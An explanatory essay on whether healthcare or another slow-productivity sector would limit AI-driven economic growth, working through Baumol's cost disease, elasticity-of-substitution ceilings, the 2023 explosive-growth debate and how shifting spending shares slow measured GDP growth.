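# Would healthcare or another slow sector hold back AI-driven economic growth?

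## Stating the claim: what it means for one sector to limit growth

Economists disagree about how far artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up economic growth, and much of the disagreement is about the parts of the economy that AI will change least. Healthcare is the usual example. Suppose machines come to write software, run factories and drive lorries at almost no cost, while a nurse still looks after about as many patients as before. People might then spend most of their income on nursing, and the whole economy's growth might slow towards that of nursing. Some economists expect a slow sector, one whose productivity AI raises little, to hold growth down however productive everything else becomes. Others reply that if the slow sector is small, the economy can grow very fast for decades before that sector holds it back. A sector may be slow because the technology falls short, the law requires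 a human, or customers want one.

### Output, productivity and the 2% record

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. Statisticians credit each industry only with its value added, which is its sales minus what it paid other firms for inputs. This avoids counting the same steel twice, once when the steelworks sells it and again in the price of a car. These amounts add up to GDP, and a sector's value-added share is its fraction of that total at current prices. Because the share depends on prices as well as output, a sector can produce more every year and still shrink as a share of GDP.

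Growth figures exclude price changes and measure changes in quantities. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) calculates by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it excludes gains from giving each worker more machines.

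The Stanford economist Charles Jones puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. At that pace income per person doubles every 35 years, and it has risen about twentyfold since the 1870s. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during that time without visibly changing the growth rate. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. This record could mean that new technology does not raise growth or, as Jones suggests in his lecture slides, that growth would have slowed without those inventions.

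A technology can make a country much richer without changing its long-run growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing electric light. Once they all had it, the extra growth stopped, but the gain in productivity remained. Economists call this a level effect. If an economy growing at 2% a year adopts a technology that raises output by 20% over ten years, it grows at about 3.9% a year for that decade and then returns to 2%. The paper contrasts the light bulb with the electric dynamo, which kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope, which made research more productive. Baily and his colleagues think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

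Recent US growth figures are consistent with an investment boom, but they provide little evidence about what AI will do to the growth rate. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported annualised growth of 4.3% for July to September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, and linked the upward revision to AI and software investment and to consumer spending. An annualised rate is the growth that a full year at the quarter's pace would bring. Output rose 1.1% over the quarter itself, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), and much of the revision to investment came from new price data for software. Over a full year, output per hour in non-farm businesses rose 2.4%, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Building a data centre also adds to GDP during construction, whether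 or not its machines later raise productivity.

### Baumol's musicians

The argument that a slow sector drags on growth goes back to *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), by the economist William Baumol. The paper divides the economy into activities where labour is only a means to a product and activities where, for practical purposes, the labour is the product. People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players a total of two and a half hours of work, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that.

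If output per hour in the air-conditioner factory doubles over a generation, the factory can double its wages without raising the cost of a unit. The orchestra has to offer its players a similar raise, or they will eventually leave for better-paid work. But the quintet still takes two and a half hours of labor, so its cost doubles. The orchestra's costs rise because the factory has improved, not because the orchestra is badly run, and they keep rising as long as the factory keeps improving.

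If customers buy less as the price rises, the slow activity shrinks and cannot hold back the economy for long. Baumol's examples were large stately houses, which had nearly vanished, and hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes, which had become small luxury trades. He thought haute cuisine restaurants might go the same way. If customers keep buying despite the higher price, or governments subsidise the activity, workers have to move into it. Baumol worked out the case in which the two sectors' outputs stay in a fixed ratio. Growth then equals the factories' productivity growth multiplied by the share of workers still in factories. If three-quarters of workers start in factories and productivity there rises 3% a year, the economy initially grows at 2.25% a year. After fifty years, 40% of workers remain in factories and growth is 1.2%; after a century, 13% remain and growth is 0.4%.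 The Baumol effect is this rise in the slow sector's relative price and share of spending, together with the loss of growth it brings.

American prices and spending have broadly fit this pattern. The book chapter *Baumol's Cost Disease* reports that from 1980 to the mid-2010s, the price of higher education rose almost twelvefold and the price of restaurant meals about threefold, while prices for clothing and household appliances stayed nearly flat. Services rose from about 40% of consumer spending in 1950 to about 70% in 2017.

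Baumol classed hospitals among the sectors where productivity grows slowly, writing that "there is no substitute for the personal attention of a physician". He also believed that an activity's technology, more than the accidents of its history, determines whether its productivity grows quickly or slowly. That view now seems too confident, because productivity in US manufacturing, his model of a fast-growing or "progressive" sector, has grown only 0.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

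### How easily one thing replaces another

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how much customers cut back on a good, relative to other goods, when its relative price rises. If σ is 0.5 and nursing becomes 10% more expensive relative to everything else, people buy about 5% less of it relative to everything else, and so spend about 5% more on it in relative terms. When σ is below one, a good's share of spending rises with its relative price, and economists call the goods complements. The share falls when σ is above one and stays constant when σ is exactly one.

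The standard way to put σ into a calculation is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [ f · S^ρ + (1 − f) · A^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here S is the slow sector's output, A is the output of everything AI makes abundant, and Y is total output, each as a multiple of its level today. The weight f, the non-automated share, is the slow sector's initial share of spending. When σ equals one, the formula becomes Y = S^f · A^(1 − f).

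Take a slow sector that begins with a quarter of spending and does not grow at all, while output of everything else rises tenfold.

| σ | Total output (today = 1) | Slow sector's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 77% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 25% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 10% |

The same technology triples output or multiplies it nearly sevenfold, depending on the elasticity of substitution in demand, σ. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the term containing A shrinks towards zero as A grows, and total output approaches a finite limit, the ceiling. Jones and Tonetti build this property into their model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where every task is essential and total production stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

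In the table, workers stay in their sectors. *Baumol's Cost Disease* gives an example in which they can move. People want exactly one hour of yoga with every head of lettuce (σ of zero), and each takes an hour of work, so twenty hours of labour provide ten of each. When lettuce-growing becomes twice as productive, some growers retrain as yoga instructors and provide all the extra yoga, and the same twenty hours provide 13.3 of each. Doubling productivity in half of this economy therefore raises consumption by a third.

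As people get richer, they tend to spend a larger fraction of their income on services, including healthcare, even when prices do not change. The CES formula leaves out this effect. A rising share for services is therefore not proof of a low σ, and estimates of σ based on spending shares alone will probably be too low.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Healthcare will hold back growth" can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

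The claim can mean that a slow sector sets the economy's growth rate in the very long run. In the CES formula, this happens if σ is below one and some part of the economy can never be automated, because spending shifts towards that part until the whole economy grows only as fast as it does. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, credit a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones with showing that this can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete. Estimates of σ and the long rise of services are both relevant evidence. The weakest part of the claim is the assumption that some tasks can never be automated, since no data can show this. The claim also leaves open when the slow sector would begin to set the growth rate.

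A stronger meaning is that the slow sector prevents high growth in the next few decades. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes roughly this position, drawing on Jones. Baumol's arithmetic shows why this does not follow from the long-run claim. If a quarter of workers still start in the slow sector and the outputs stay in a fixed ratio, but productivity elsewhere rises at 30% a year instead of 3%, growth begins above 22%. Ten years later it has fallen to about 4%, but output has more than tripled. The claim about the next few decades therefore requires evidence that the long-run claim does not, on how large the non-automated share is and how quickly AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Past episodes of automation are also relevant, but only if AI resembles them.

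The most drastic meaning is that the slow sector stops other sectors from producing because they need its supplies. Conversable Economist retells the standard example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Economists call a part or task a weak link if it limits the whole because the others cannot replace it. Jones adds the supply chains that broke during Covid-19 and the machines that chipmakers need from the Dutch firm ASML. Testing this claim would require looking at which industries buy from the slow sector, how much more they need as they expand, and how fast they find alternatives when supplies fail. Healthcare seems a poor candidate because households use most of it, and a car plant does not need more healthcare to make more cars. In Baumol's basic model, the slow sector does not stop production elsewhere either. The two sectors compete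 for workers but sell each other nothing, and the factories make more every year even as their workforce shrinks. A later review, *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, considers what changes when firms buy services as inputs.

### The 2023 debate

*The Great Inflection?*, a written exchange published in June 2023, was the clearest early statement of both sides. In it, Matt Clancy, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the research group Epoch, debated whether AI able to do most or all of the tasks people do would lead to explosive growth. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, and mostly expected any such growth to be near the low end of the definition.

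Besiroglu argues that an economy that doubles its workers and machines more than doubles its output, because it also finds more ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once. Slow human population growth has limited this feedback loop, but investors can quickly multiply digital workers, which are computations on chips.

Clancy answered with the example of an assembly line, adapted from the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Inventing enough to produce 2% growth requires many different tasks, all of which must be done. If machines do half of them instantly, progress is no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. But if the displaced people retrain for the remaining tasks, each one has twice as many workers and progress takes half the time. As long as machines take over 1% of tasks a year and inventing gets 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays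 at 2%, which is how the twentieth century looks. For growth to speed up, AI has to take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

The assembly-line reasoning allows for faster growth than Clancy's odds might suggest. If 90% of tasks were automated at once, each remaining task would have ten times as many people working on it, and progress would be ten times as fast until rising difficulty offset the gain. His pessimism therefore rests mainly on his expectation that automation will be slow. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks": robots that do not yet exist, crops and clinical trials that cannot be rushed, licensing rules, and audiences who want live performers. He thought no single bottleneck would be decisive, but together they would spread the change over a long period. He also kept returning to the historical record, in which machines had replaced dockworkers, assembly-line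 workers and human calculators, and the reward for automating the remaining tasks had kept rising, but the growth rate had not changed.

Besiroglu replied that a sceptic has to show that AI cannot do a large part of the work, "say on the order of 25% or more", not just that some bottleneck tasks exist. Even then, he argued, output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude, and growth would still be explosive if that took decades rather than a century. He added that earlier machines automated small pieces of production and forced costly reorganisation around them, whereas one general AI system could take over many tasks together. He also expected investors to target the tasks that were limiting output.

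His numbers are worth checking against the CES formula. With 75% of tasks automated, he said, one might conservatively need ten times as many digital workers to match a doubling of all human inputs. That implies a σ of about 0.34. At that value, unlimited digital labour in the automated tasks roughly doubles the economy's effective labour, and moving every human into the remaining quarter of the tasks multiplies the result by four. The total is about eightfold, a little short of one order of magnitude, so the upper part of his range needs easier substitution than he assumed here. (He was counting tasks, too, and a quarter of tasks need not be a quarter of spending.)

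Neither man changed his view much. Clancy doubted that growth models can say much about conditions so unlike those they were built to explain. Besiroglu ended with a range of 25% to 75%. In their paper later that year, he and Ege Erdil put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, using a stricter threshold for explosive growth of 30% a year. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) still traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each camp takes weak links.

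Under the definition they shared, output must grow about sixfold in ten years, which is a rate of 20% a year. If the ceiling on output is less than six times its starting level, that cannot happen, however fast automation proceeds. If capital keeps pace with labour, Besiroglu's eightfold rise would average about 20% a year if rapid automation produced it in eleven or twelve years, but only about 7% if it took thirty.

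## Calculating the ceiling: how rich an economy can get with one sector left out

A decade of explosive growth would raise output 6.2-fold. Whether an economy with a slow sector has room for that much growth depends on the non-automated share (f) and the elasticity of substitution (σ). It also depends on whether workers and machines can move into the slow sector once they are no longer needed elsewhere, which the CES formula doesn't specify.

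### Deriving the two ceilings

American healthcare, the slow sector in this example, made up 18% of the US economy in 2024, according to official figures in RSM's *Health care industry trend watch* (2026). Suppose AI did nothing for healthcare but made the output of every other sector unlimited. Neither assumption is realistic, but together they give the most that automating the rest of the economy could achieve.

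When σ is 0.5, ρ equals −1 and the CES formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.18/S + 0.82/A)

Here S is the output of healthcare and A that of everything else. As A grows, 0.82/A shrinks towards zero, until only the healthcare term matters and Y = S/0.18. If the same staff go on treating the same number of patients, S stays at 1, and total output ends up at 1/0.18, or 5.6 times today's. For any σ below one, the same steps give

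Ceiling if inputs stay in place = f^(−σ/(1−σ))

In that world, though, nobody outside healthcare has any work left to do. Suppose they all retrain as healthcare workers, and the country turns its offices and factories into clinics. Healthcare then goes from using 18% of the country's workers and capital to using all of it, and provides 5.6 times as much care. Since Y = S/0.18, total output reaches 5.6 × 5.6, or about 31 times today's level. In general, free movement multiplies the ceiling by 1/f:

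Ceiling if inputs can move = f^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/f = f^(−1/(1−σ))

This step assumes that healthcare's initial share of workers and capital equals its share of spending, and that workers who move into it are as productive as those already there. Jones and Tonetti derive the ceiling for when workers and capital stay in their current sectors, and Erdil and Besiroglu derive the ceiling for when workers and capital move. The table gives both ceilings as multiples of today's output.

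| f | Inputs move, σ near 0 | Inputs move, σ = 0.3 | Inputs move, σ = 0.5 | Inputs stay, σ near 0 | Inputs stay, σ = 0.3 | Inputs stay, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 27 | 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.18 (roughly US healthcare) | 5.6 | 11.6 | 31 | 1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 1 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |

Seven of the twelve ceilings with free movement leave room for a 6.2-fold rise, compared with only one of the twelve without movement. If healthcare were the only slow sector and inputs could move freely, any σ above about 0.06 would leave enough room for that rise. Healthcare's size alone is therefore a weak argument against explosive growth. The argument holds only if workers cannot move into healthcare, customers accept almost no substitutes for it, or other slow sectors make f much larger.

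Both ceilings rise in proportion to the slow sector's own productivity. If AI let the same staff provide 50% more care, every healthcare figure in the table would rise by half, and the 31 would become 46. The ceilings also rise in proportion to the total stock of workers and machines, which the formulas hold constant. An economy with unlimited factories could presumably build many more hospitals and scanners, so the true limit is probably higher for services that rely heavily on equipment. But the formulas also assume that σ stays the same however rich people become. Nobody has observed an economy in which everything except healthcare was practically free, so a figure such as 31 is an extrapolation far beyond any data.

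### Why the ceiling disappears when σ reaches one

When σ is exactly one, the formula is Y = S^f · A^(1 − f), and output grows without limit as A grows. With f at 0.18, each doubling of everything else raises total output by about 77%, however many doublings came before. When σ is above one, ρ is positive, so the term containing A grows without limit and can make up for any shortage of S. Customers who find nursing expensive keep replacing it with other things. Jones and Tonetti point out that in this case making even a single task infinitely productive would make total output infinite, which is one reason they find a σ below one more natural.

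The ceiling stops mattering in practice well before σ gets that high. At a σ of 0.75, an economy with a healthcare-sized slow sector and free movement could still grow about 950-fold before reaching it.

These multiples measure output as customers value it when prices change, which is roughly what official growth statistics try to capture. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (Coey, 2025) describes an economy that makes only houses and code. People want one unit of code with every house, half the workers start in each trade, and only coding improves. Programmers gradually become builders, and the output of both goods approaches double its starting level, matching the table's figure for f of 0.50 and σ near zero. If σ is somewhat higher, the output of code can grow without limit. Total output would then also grow without limit if code were valued at its old price. But standard growth figures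 weight each product by its current share of spending, and code's share goes to zero.

Coey's main point is that an economy can become vastly richer before its growth falls to zero. An economy that stops growing at 31 times today's output is an example. He adds that cumulative growth figures track living standards only if people divide their income the same way when they get richer, except for changes in response to prices.

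### Why it helps when workers move into the slow sector

Standard growth accounting splits growth in output per worker into the gains within each industry and the effect of workers changing industries. The second part tends to be negative in historical data, because people have moved towards industries where productivity grows slowly. This seems to support the impression Baumol's theory can give that growth slows because workers move into slow sectors, and that keeping them out would help.

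Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, find that the Baumol effect stays small if σ is large enough or if workers and capital can move freely. Their *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* proves that such movement raises aggregate growth. They argue that the usual accounting is wrong because it holds prices constant. If workers stay in the fast sector, it produces more goods, but the price of those goods has to fall steeply for them all to sell.

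In the model, each sector's output is its productivity times its number of workers, and customers choose according to the CES formula. Suppose σ is 0.5 and productivity rises tenfold in the fast sector but does not change in the slow one. If workers cannot move, the fast sector produces ten times as much, and customers buy it all only if its relative price falls a hundredfold. Spending on the fast sector therefore falls tenfold relative to spending on the slow one. If workers can move, they do so until wages are equal, and the fast sector's relative price falls only tenfold, in line with its relative costs. Customers then buy about 3.2 times as much from the fast sector relative to the slow one, and relative spending falls by a factor of about 3.2.

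Aggregate growth is an average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. The fast sector keeps a larger share when workers can leave it, so its productivity gains add more to aggregate growth. Filippucci and colleagues show that this holds for every σ except σ = 1, where spending shares stay constant and workers don't need to change sectors.

In the healthcare example, with f at 0.18, σ at 0.5 and a tenfold rise in productivity everywhere else, total output rises 5.2-fold if workers can move freely between sectors, but only 3.8-fold if they stay where they are. Free movement lets the economy use part of the productivity gain to provide more healthcare. Healthcare's share of workers rises from 18% to 41%, and people end up with 2.3 times as much healthcare and 7.2 times as much of everything else. Without that movement, people get ten times as much of everything else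 but no extra healthcare.

The proof compares inputs that move freely between sectors with inputs that cannot move at all, and real economies are somewhere in between. A lorry driver cannot become a surgeon in a year, and licensing rules and a shortage of training places could hold back even willing recruits. The ceiling for inputs that stay in place is probably the better guide to the first few years of a very fast change, while the ceiling for inputs that move is better for a change that takes decades.

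### Published results in the same terms

Economists and AI researchers have published very different figures for what partial automation could achieve, mostly because they chose different values for f and σ and made different assumptions about movement.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold. Their economy starts with a fixed stock of inputs spread evenly over many tasks, all of them necessary. AI then performs 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and all the inputs move to the remaining 10%, so each remaining task gets ten times as much. If f, the share of tasks not automated, is 0.1 and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output rises by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)) = 100.

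They suggested that σ would have to be below about a third to block very large gains. But with f at 0.1 and inputs free to move, the ceiling is still 32 when σ is a third, and it never falls below 10 however low σ is. A low σ rules out large gains only if f is larger or inputs cannot move.

In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold with a quarter of tasks left to people. If workers can move freely between tasks, a tenfold rise requires σ to be at least 0.4, and a hundredfold rise requires at least 0.7. In Clancy's assembly-line example, machines do half the tasks (f = 0.5) and σ is near zero, so the ceiling is 1 if the displaced workers stay idle and 2 if they retrain.

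*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in The Gradient by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, describes an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. They say that if AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy may only double in size. They give no spending shares or elasticities, and they add in a footnote that the exact numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes. If each activity starts with half of spending, the economy grows 1.98-fold when σ is near zero and writers can become builders. It grows by exactly the same amount when σ is 0.5 and nobody can change jobs.

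Either way, the example depends on writing being half the economy. If writing were 2% of it, the same breakthrough would raise output by about 2%.

Jones says in his lecture slides that unlimited output of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. Software's share is 2%, so unlimited software would make the United States just 2% richer. The derivation, in his paper with Tonetti, assumes that inputs stay in place. If AI automates a share s of the economy, output rises to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level. The rule in the slides holds when σ is 0.5 and s is small. At σ of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use as their baseline, unlimited software adds less than 1%, and at 0.75 it adds about 6%. The calculation covers only the tasks that software performs now. If better software also took over tasks from people, s would be larger than 2%.

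The same paper makes the calculation for larger values of s. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP. Unlimited automation of half of that work, roughly the part that someone could do remotely on a computer, would raise GDP by 19% at σ of 0.3 (the paper gives 18%). Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which AI eventually does all but 5% of tasks, with the exceptions including work such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a confused dementia patient at night. If those remaining tasks make up 5% of costs, output rises to 3.6 times its initial level at the same σ.

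The last column of the table below keeps each result's f and σ and reverses its assumption about movement.

| Result | f | σ | Assumed movement | Output (today = 1) | With movement reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu: 90% of tasks | 0.10 | 0.5 | Free | 100 | 10 |
| Clancy and Besiroglu: Besiroglu's 75% of tasks | 0.25 | 0.4 to 0.7 | Free | 10 to 100 | 2.5 to 25 |
| The Gradient: 100-fold faster writing | 0.50 | Near 0 | Free | 2 | 1 |
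| Jones: unlimited software | 0.98 | 0.5 | None | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Jones and Tonetti: half of labour's work | 0.67 | 0.3 | None | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| Jones and Tonetti: all but 5% of tasks | 0.05 | 0.3 | None | 3.6 | 72 |

Movement hardly matters when AI automates 2% of the economy, because there are few people to move, but it matters enormously when AI automates 95%. Jones also notes in his slides that strengthening 17 of a chain's 20 links without limit can have modest effects. If each link accounts for a twentieth of costs and σ is 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold when everyone stays at their old link and 15-fold when they all move to the three links that were not strengthened. Jones and Tonetti treat the calculations without movement as warm-up exercises. In the main part of their paper, workers concentrate on the tasks that machines have not taken over, which raises productivity.

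All of these results also depend on f, which is hard to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as a fraction of tasks. Jones and Tonetti use shares of cost instead, because the fraction of tasks that machines have taken over is hard to observe. National accounts include cost shares, but these measure only how large an activity is today, and forecasters still have to judge how much of it AI won't automate.

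The online essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* makes this criticism of calculations about knowledge work. It uses Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about parallel computing, which puts the ceiling at 1/f and so matches the case with free movement and σ near zero. The essay objects that researchers take f from studies of how people spend their working time. These studies record, for example, how long doctors spend with patients, but they don't test whether good care needs all that time. They can also mislead in the other direction, since a sensible employer could abolish some paperwork without any AI. The essay suggests looking for the organisations that get the same results with the least human time, which would at least show how low f has already gone in some places.

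Uncertainty about f matters more as σ rises. With free movement, raising f from 0.10 to 0.25 cuts the ceiling from 10 to 4 when σ is near zero, and from 100 to 16 when σ is 0.5.

### What finite gains achieve

Erdil and Besiroglu warned that their figures look more impressive than they should because they assume infinitely productive AI. No technology is unlimited, and the largest ceilings are the hardest to approach. In 2023 they estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. They also noted that if AI could never supply more than nine times today's inputs on each task, even full automation would raise output only tenfold.

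Under the same limit, the hundredfold gain in Erdil and Besiroglu's partial-automation case, where people still do a tenth of the tasks, falls to about ninefold. To get halfway to the ceiling, AI would have to supply 90 times today's inputs on every automated task. They also acknowledged that they had no good evidence for any particular value of f, and that the gain might arrive too slowly to count as explosive growth. They considered this argument weaker than their others.

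For a finite rise in productivity outside the slow sector, with workers free to move, the formula is

Y = [ f + (1 − f) · g^(−(1−σ)) ]^(−1/(1−σ))

where g is the new level of productivity outside the slow sector as a multiple of the old one. With f at 0.18, it gives these results.

| Productivity outside healthcare | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
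| 100 times | 5.3 | 9.1 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 times | 5.5 | 11.0 | 23.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.6 | 11.6 | 31 |

A tenfold rise in productivity outside healthcare makes the whole economy about four or five times as rich, whichever of these elasticities is right. The economy therefore misses out on half or more of what a tenfold rise in every sector would have brought. At this scale, whether workers move between sectors matters more than σ. If they stay in place, the three figures in the top row fall to 1.0, 2.1 and 3.8. The value of σ becomes decisive only when the productivity gains are much larger. A tenfold rise brings the economy more than two-thirds of the way to its ceiling when σ is near zero, but only a sixth of the way when σ is 0.5.

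Every figure in the top row is below the 6.2 that a decade of explosive growth requires. With free movement and no other source of growth, productivity outside healthcare would have to rise about 14-fold within the decade if σ is 0.5, or about 20-fold if σ is 0.3.

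## Turning the ceiling into a growth rate: timing and shifting shares

The ceiling limits how rich an economy can get, but the growth rate also depends on how long the economy takes to get there. A tenfold rise in productivity outside healthcare makes the economy 5.2 times as rich if σ is 0.5 and workers can move. If that takes ten years, output grows 17.9% a year, which is nearly explosive. If it takes fifty years, output grows 3.3% a year, not far above the long-run American growth rate of 2% per person.

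| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.2% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 5.2-fold (tenfold productivity outside healthcare) | 17.9% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| 31-fold (the ceiling with healthcare left out) | 41% | 18.7% | 7.1% |

A ceiling also limits how long any growth rate can last. If output can rise at most 31-fold, it can grow 10% a year for about 36 years, or 20% a year for about 19.

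The rates in the table are averages, and a new technology rarely spreads at a constant pace. Suppose the 5.2-fold rise takes twenty years, but output rises 2.3-fold in the middle five. Growth then averages 8.6% a year over the whole period and about 18% a year in those five years. Forecasts of a few years of extreme growth and of a moderate long-run average could therefore both be right.

### Why the fast sectors count for less each year

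Since aggregate growth weights each sector by its current value-added share, the same 20% improvement in manufacturing adds less to GDP each year when σ is below one. (The examples below hold the total number of workers and machines constant.)

Filippucci and colleagues derive how quickly the fast sectors' share shrinks. If workers can move freely,

fast sectors' share ÷ slow sector's share = initial ratio × R^(σ − 1)

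where R is the rise in the fast sectors' productivity relative to the slow sector's. At a σ of 0.5, a fourfold rise in relative productivity halves the ratio. If workers cannot move, the exponent becomes (σ − 1)/σ, and the same fourfold rise cuts the ratio to a quarter.

Suppose healthcare starts at 18% of spending and its productivity grows 1% a year, while productivity everywhere else grows 20% a year. Suppose also that σ is 0.5 and workers move freely between sectors. Growth begins at 0.82 × 20% + 0.18 × 1%, or 16.6%. After ten years, productivity has risen 6.2-fold outside healthcare and 1.1-fold within it, so R, the ratio of the two, is 5.6. The ratio of non-healthcare to healthcare spending has fallen from 4.6 to 1.9, which leaves 66% of spending outside healthcare. Growth is now 0.66 × 20% + 0.34 × 1%, or 13.5%.

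| Years from the start | Healthcare's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 16.6% | 1 |
| 10 | 34% | 13.5% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 55% | 9.5% | 11.5 |
| 30 | 74% | 5.9% | 23 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.1% | 45 |

In this example, healthcare does eventually pull growth down towards its own 1%, but the claim about the next few decades is false. Growth stays above 10% for almost nineteen years, and when it has fallen to 5.9%, after thirty years, the economy is 23 times as rich. The shift in spending still greatly reduces output, which would have risen about 94-fold over the same period if healthcare's share had stayed at 18%.

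The result depends heavily on the inputs. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Output after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 23 |
| Workers cannot change sectors | 16.6% | 9.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 7.3 |
| The slow sector starts at half of spending | 10.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 4.7 |
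| Productivity outside healthcare grows 5% a year | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.3 |

With 5% growth outside healthcare, the economy never grows fast, but its growth barely slows and is still 3.5% after fifty years. Healthcare's share reaches only 28% after thirty years because the gap between the two parts of the economy widens slowly. Output rises 3.3-fold over those thirty years, compared with 3.5-fold if the shares had not moved, so the Baumol effect reduces output only slightly. Growth is low in this case because everything else improves only modestly.

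The Baumol effect is therefore largest where AI succeeds most. For a slow sector like healthcare to keep growth slow over the next twenty years, it would have to be much bigger than healthcare is, workers would have to be unable to move into it, or σ would have to be lower. Otherwise, a forecast of slow growth has to assume slow productivity growth outside healthcare. That assumption is easy to defend, since growth of 20% a year for thirty years would multiply productivity outside healthcare by 237.

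### How GDP counts goods that become almost free

After thirty years in the main example, people have 5.6 times as much healthcare and 74 times as much of everything else. The measured rise in total output depends on which year's prices are used to add the two together. Output has risen 62-fold at first-year prices, because goods that now cost almost nothing are still counted at their old prices. It has risen only 7.3-fold at thirtieth-year prices, because healthcare by then makes up most of spending.

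Statistical agencies use chain-weighting to avoid choosing one year's prices. They calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring years using prices from around that time, then multiply the yearly figures together. Each product's weight therefore stays close to its current share of spending. In the example, chain-weighting gives about a 23-fold rise.

Chain-weighting also means that GDP can grow slowly while output of most products is still growing fast. In the fiftieth year of the example, output outside healthcare grows by more than 10%, even though workers are still leaving for healthcare. But spending outside healthcare is only 6% of the total, so GDP grows by 2.1%.

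By then output has already risen 45-fold, so slow growth need not mean modest living standards. On a smaller scale, artificial light became vastly cheaper, and most of the benefit never appeared in GDP. Slow growth could still cause trouble for governments, whose ability to carry debt depends on future revenue. Living standards also rise far less than 45-fold for anyone who mainly needs nursing care.

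The example also holds σ constant for half a century, which is probably too pessimistic. As the relative price of healthcare rises, inventing a substitute for it becomes more profitable. Baumol acknowledged in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance.

### How much shifting shares have slowed growth so far

The Baumol effect has occurred in the United States, but it seems to have been modest. *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2006) used industry data for 1948 to 2001 and found that industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Their growing share of the economy lowered overall productivity growth by an estimated 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

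A later study, *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022), extends the period to 2019 and gets lower figures. It divides the US economy into 63 industries and keeps each industry's actual productivity growth, but freezes its value-added share at the average for 1948 to 1952. With shares frozen, TFP would have grown 0.81% a year from 1949 to 2019, instead of 0.57%. That difference of 0.24 percentage points a year would have left TFP 18% higher by 2019.

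The loss in labour productivity growth was smaller, at 0.16 points a year. Many industries with slow growth already had high output per worker, so workers moving into them raised the average level. Many also added capital per worker faster than other industries did.

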